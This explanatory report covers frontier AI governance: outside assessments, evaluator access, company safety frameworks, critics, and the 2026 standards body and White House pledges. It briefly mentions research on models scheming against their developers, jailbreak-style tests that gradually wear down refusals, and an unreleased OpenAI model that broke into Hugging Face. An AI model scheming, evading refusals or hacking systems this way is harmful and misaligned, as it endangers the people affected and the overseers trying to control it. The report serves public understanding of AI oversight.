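Cyber safeguards are also harder to design, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw may want to repair it. A classifier therefore needs information about who is asking and what the target is, as well as the request itself. Some developers are trying programmes that give vetted defenders more capable tools, but credentials can be faked, and a trusted organisation can employ someone who would misuse the tools.

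### Bringing in outsiders

In the biology example, the company now has test results, safeguards and an argument for release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three things an outside organisation can do with them.

An outside assessment can confirm a company's findings by checking its work. In replication, assessors rerun some of the tests, perhaps those where the model fell just short of the threshold. This can reveal coding errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. In a methodology review, they examine whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to help make a weapon. In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from the evidence to the decision. They might notice that the company treated a lack of evidence of danger as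 evidence of safety. But if they don't test the model themselves, they could miss a safeguard that looks sound in the company's documents but fails in use.

Outsiders use their own methods to test robustness. One method is open-ended assessment, in which they choose what to test and how. The Forum's examples are METR's work on autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's work looking for signs of models scheming against their users or developers. Another is adversarial testing, in which they try to break the safeguards, for example through a long conversation that gradually wears down the model's refusals.

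Supplementation means that third parties lend the company expertise or staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design the tests. This could improve the tests, but it isn't an independent check. A company could truthfully say it had worked with third parties even if none of them had examined its safety claims.

Even open-ended assessment does not have to come from outside the company. The Forum writes that it can involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. These assessors may find real problems, but they still work for the company that wants to release the model.

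### How much access outsiders should have

The Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate" and says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", which leaves the company to decide whether anyone checks its work and how much they see. It also writes that these assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. That is reasonable, since outsiders who visit for a week can't know a model as well as the people who built it. The Forum doesn't explain what should happen if an assessor disagrees with the company, and doesn't require either side to publish the findings.

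The companies have serious reasons for caution. An assessor could leak trade secrets, or safeguard details that would help attackers. Rerunning a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Few organisations have the necessary skills and security, and their results are hard to compare without shared technical standards.

But limited access can make an outside assessment much less informative. The Forum writes that a representative version of the model and existing documentation "may be sufficient" for an open-ended assessment, and that a version with less safety training may help. In its advice on companies' own bottleneck assessments, it treats testing such a version as good practice, because safety training can hide what a model can do. Without that version, outsiders could miss a danger that the company's own staff would find.

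Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time. They note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can send prompts to the model and read its answers, with little other information. This might be enough for a minor update.
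- At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. This would suit a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
- At the highest level, they can examine the model's internal workings in full, retrain it, and see comprehensive information. This might suit a model with a step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results.

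Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the security risk by letting evaluators work through a controlled interface, limiting what each person sees, and keeping sensitive documents in a secure room. A dedicated contact and standard terms could reduce the burden on staff. Other industries already use similar measures.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the companies' point about secrecy to argue for auditors. Because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, the public can't check them, so auditors with secure access have to. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

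The security concerns are a good reason to control how assessors access a model, but a weak reason to let the company decide whether anyone gets access. If access is voluntary, a company that expects bad results can avoid the test or choose a narrow one. Assessors who depend on the company for future access may also hesitate to criticise it. The shortage of qualified assessors is a stronger objection to requiring outside assessment, because a rushed audit by unqualified people could be falsely reassuring. One answer is to require it only for models near or past a capability threshold, where the Forum itself considers outside assessment particularly valuable.

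A requirement would also have to specify what access means. The European Union's Code of Practice calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain what that means in practice.

Auditors also need agreed standards. In August 2025, the Forum said it planned a further publication that would map confirmation, robustness and supplementation to the testing terms and standards other industries already use. The Forum's list of publications includes no such paper up to the end of July 2026. The closest item is the Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter to the American standards agency about a planned standard for testing AI systems, but the Forum did not present it as the planned mapping.

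## How far members' practice has converged, and what critics say

In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum set out its aim of making companies' assurances comparable and acknowledged "significant variation" in how they carried out their frameworks. Whether that variation has shrunk depends on whether one compares the words companies use, the parts their documents contain, or how they act when a model becomes dangerous. Their assurances are comparable only if they act alike when that happens.

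Members' frameworks use fairly similar vocabulary. In June 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all wrote of "capability thresholds", Google of "critical capability levels" and Amazon of "critical capability thresholds". These differences matter little, since a reader can translate between the terms. The frameworks are also similar in structure. All six member firms name severe risks, set thresholds for them and describe the safeguards that should follow. The firms differ much more over when a threshold requires action.

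### Dangerous compared with what?

To judge whether its model adds too much risk, a company needs a baseline to measure from. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds in its June 2025 report on thresholds. The company can compare every model with the world at one date, such as 2023 (a fixed baseline), or compare each model with whatever is available at the time, including rivals' models (a marginal baseline).

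The weakness of the marginal baseline is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose experts could score risk in points, and every company refused to release a model that added more than 3 points to the existing risk. If five companies released models one after another, and each added 2 points, total risk would rise by 10 points without any company breaking its rule. A fixed baseline with the same limit would stop the second model, which would bring the total to 4.

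But a fixed baseline can require sacrifices that achieve little. If four such models are already on sale, withholding a fifth that is no more capable may prevent hardly any harm. The Forum adds that a company with a fixed standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A marginal baseline, however, lets the least careful company shift the starting point for everyone.

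The Forum's report gives these positions for mid-2025, except that OpenAI's 2021 comparison comes from its biological and chemical threshold:

| Company | What it compared a model with | How rivals could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | The Forum mentions no such provision |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline | It could reconsider them if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
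| Google | Other widely available models, when adjusting security levels | Its adoption of them could depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | The Forum mentions no such provision |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including models with downloadable weights | The Forum mentions no such provision |
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021 | It could adjust them if a rival released a similar system without comparable protection |

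None of the six companies held to a fixed standard throughout. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared models with existing tools, so as those tools improved, a model had to do more to count as dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI used a fixed date to judge what a model could do, but left themselves room to relax their safeguards if a rival did not use them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both attached conditions to relaxing their safeguards. Anthropic would keep stronger safeguards than the rival and call for regulation. OpenAI would first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than its competitors. These conditions would slow a decline in standards but might not stop it, because a careful company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

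The difference could decide whether a company acts at all. A new model might help novices make a pathogen about as much as a downloadable model released a month earlier. That help would be large compared with the tools of 2021 but close to nothing compared with the downloadable model. OpenAI and Microsoft could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from identical test results, even though their frameworks have much the same parts.

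The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question that would benefit from common practice. As one approach, it suggests that companies could promise standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that norm is. This would discourage a company from adopting weaker safeguards than its rivals, but it would not prevent the norm from weakening if all companies relaxed their standards together.

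### What has changed since June 2025

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy in response to this problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

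Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives the reasoning at more length. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

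The two lists differ only slightly for some dangers and widely for others. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation by itself. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, which does not commit it to reaching that level.

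Anthropic must now also publish Risk Reports that explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and it aims to have outsiders review them. It has also begun publishing safety goals and grading its own progress, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, but the company no longer makes an unconditional promise to stop. The Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds made no exception for competitors' actions.

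OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new system. It had judged earlier models to be at the High level.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and kept many research jobs paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. The threshold may not have been the only cause, since another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing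 AI models. OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

The break-in also shows the weakness in the Forum's 2024 outline, which would let a company respond to an unsafe model by pausing only "deployment to the public". This model did damage even though the public did not have access to it.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds that it had mostly written in 2023. There are good reasons to revise rules that old. But a company that changes a threshold as its models reach it can also weaken the threshold, and outsiders would need to compare the two versions closely to tell.

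The members have also diverged on which risks to include. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI removed mass persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

There has been some convergence, though, in how companies account for their rivals. In 2025 Google already made its safeguards partly conditional on what the rest of the field did, and Anthropic has now moved in that direction. This change, if it counts as harmonisation, makes each company's assurances harder to interpret because they depend on what others do.

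### Outside gradings

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 52%.

That last figure suggests that the frameworks still differ considerably, since even the best could add 17 percentage points by borrowing from the others. It also shows how far the whole industry is from the researchers' standard. Hardly any company set a numerical limit on risk or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. However, half of the 12 companies are not Forum members, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did.

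The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct more broadly. In July 2025, its expert reviewers used 33 indicators to give Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. They did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, so the results cannot show whether the six members were becoming more alike. A year later, the institute found that several frameworks had become more detailed, but companies can add detail in different ways, so this doesn't show whether their practice had converged either.

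When discussing variation among companies, the Forum cites a British study, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by Buhl, Bucknell and Masterson. The study describes promising practices companies could adopt for identifying risks, reducing them and governing the process, but it doesn't score the companies.

### Why the frameworks resemble one another

The Forum's papers are only one possible reason for the similarities. The Seoul commitments, on which the Forum partly based its outline, had already asked companies for most of the same parts. Companies writing a framework for the Paris deadline could also copy from Anthropic and OpenAI.

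Law has since become another cause of convergence. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. In Europe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice in 2025, while Meta refused. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules.

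These laws affect the structure of frameworks more than the level of risk they allow. California requires companies to describe their thresholds but lets them choose those thresholds. Because the state can punish a company for breaking its own rules, companies have a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. Anthropic plans to use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. Companies' compliance documents could therefore become more alike while their voluntary commitments diverge.

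Legislation has also drawn on company frameworks. GovAI says they served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A feature that appears in both a company's policy and a statute may therefore have started in either.

No source isolates the Forum's effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks within about three months of the November 2024 outline. The Forum may have helped them, but the Paris deadline fell in the same period and could also explain the timing. The baseline would be a better test, because the Forum identified it as a subject companies should harmonise on. Anthropic later changed its approach to the baseline because it was worried about competitors, and it mentions "industry groups" only as one way to promote its recommendations.

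### Criticism and replies

Few critics have addressed the Forum's nine papers directly. One comment comes close, but it is about institutions rather than the papers' content. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, an unnamed person who had worked with the Forum doubted that organisations of this type necessarily solve the problem. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new body.

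Company frameworks have drawn much more criticism, and a central complaint is that they lack numerical limits on risk. The Forum replies that AI developers don't have the records of past failures that other industries use to set such limits, and that society should help decide how much risk is acceptable. Both points are fair, but a company could still publish a provisional estimate with its uncertainty. Without such estimates, outsiders can't tell whether two companies that both call a risk acceptable are accepting similar levels of risk.

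Critics also object that companies can loosen their promises. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause about rivals and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. After Anthropic's 2026 revision, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to change and that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe. This is a serious argument for coordination, but also a concession that a voluntary framework may give way under the competitive pressure it was supposed to withstand.

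On vague wording, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The Forum concedes that companies have not defined "significant" help.

Critics also object to the frameworks' narrow scope, especially since OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The Forum defends covering only a few risks by arguing that the frameworks are an extra layer of protection against sudden or irreversible disasters, and that companies have other policies for other harms. That defence works only if companies treat the omitted harms just as seriously under those other policies.

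A broader group of critics rejects self-regulation itself. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler argues for ensuring that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Stan reports that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised the industry's reliance on policing itself. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies and so has its own interest in who writes the rules, but firms that help write a standard do have a conflict of interest, because they can choose one they already meet.

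Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has argued that a testing body would need substantial money, probably mostly from industry, to hire experts and pay for computing power. This is a reason companies might fund such a body, but it doesn't justify giving them control of it. Anthropic's policy is closer to the critics' position, recommending that third parties govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

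The members have not agreed on what should replace self-regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found varied proposals without clear rules.

### A rival body and the White House pledges

In autumn 2026, some of the Forum's members began to pursue similar goals outside it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The idea grew out of a proposal Hassabis made in July. Stan reports that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

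The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing, incident reporting and auditors. According to 李, it would also work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which overlaps with the Forum's work on frameworks. The planners were still discussing whether it should test models itself and how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They did not expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments. If the body can test models and certify auditors, it could check whether companies follow a standard, which the Forum cannot do through its papers. But Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined.

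On 29 September, six companies signed safety pledges at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, submit to outside assessment, and have an independent board committee review their progress. The signatories were Forum members Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Two other Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

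The pledges had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
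| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The companies' promise to hire auditors is firmer than the Forum's advice to use outside assessment "where appropriate". But they will hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company also sets its own standards, so all six could pass their audits with different levels of safety.

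The pledges remain voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers them a positive step in many ways but says they leave other questions unanswered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* supports the safeguards but predicts that companies will keep racing until safety failures hurt them more than moving fast helps them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability and regulation.

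Neither the reported plans for the standards body nor the published White House deadlines give the Forum a role.
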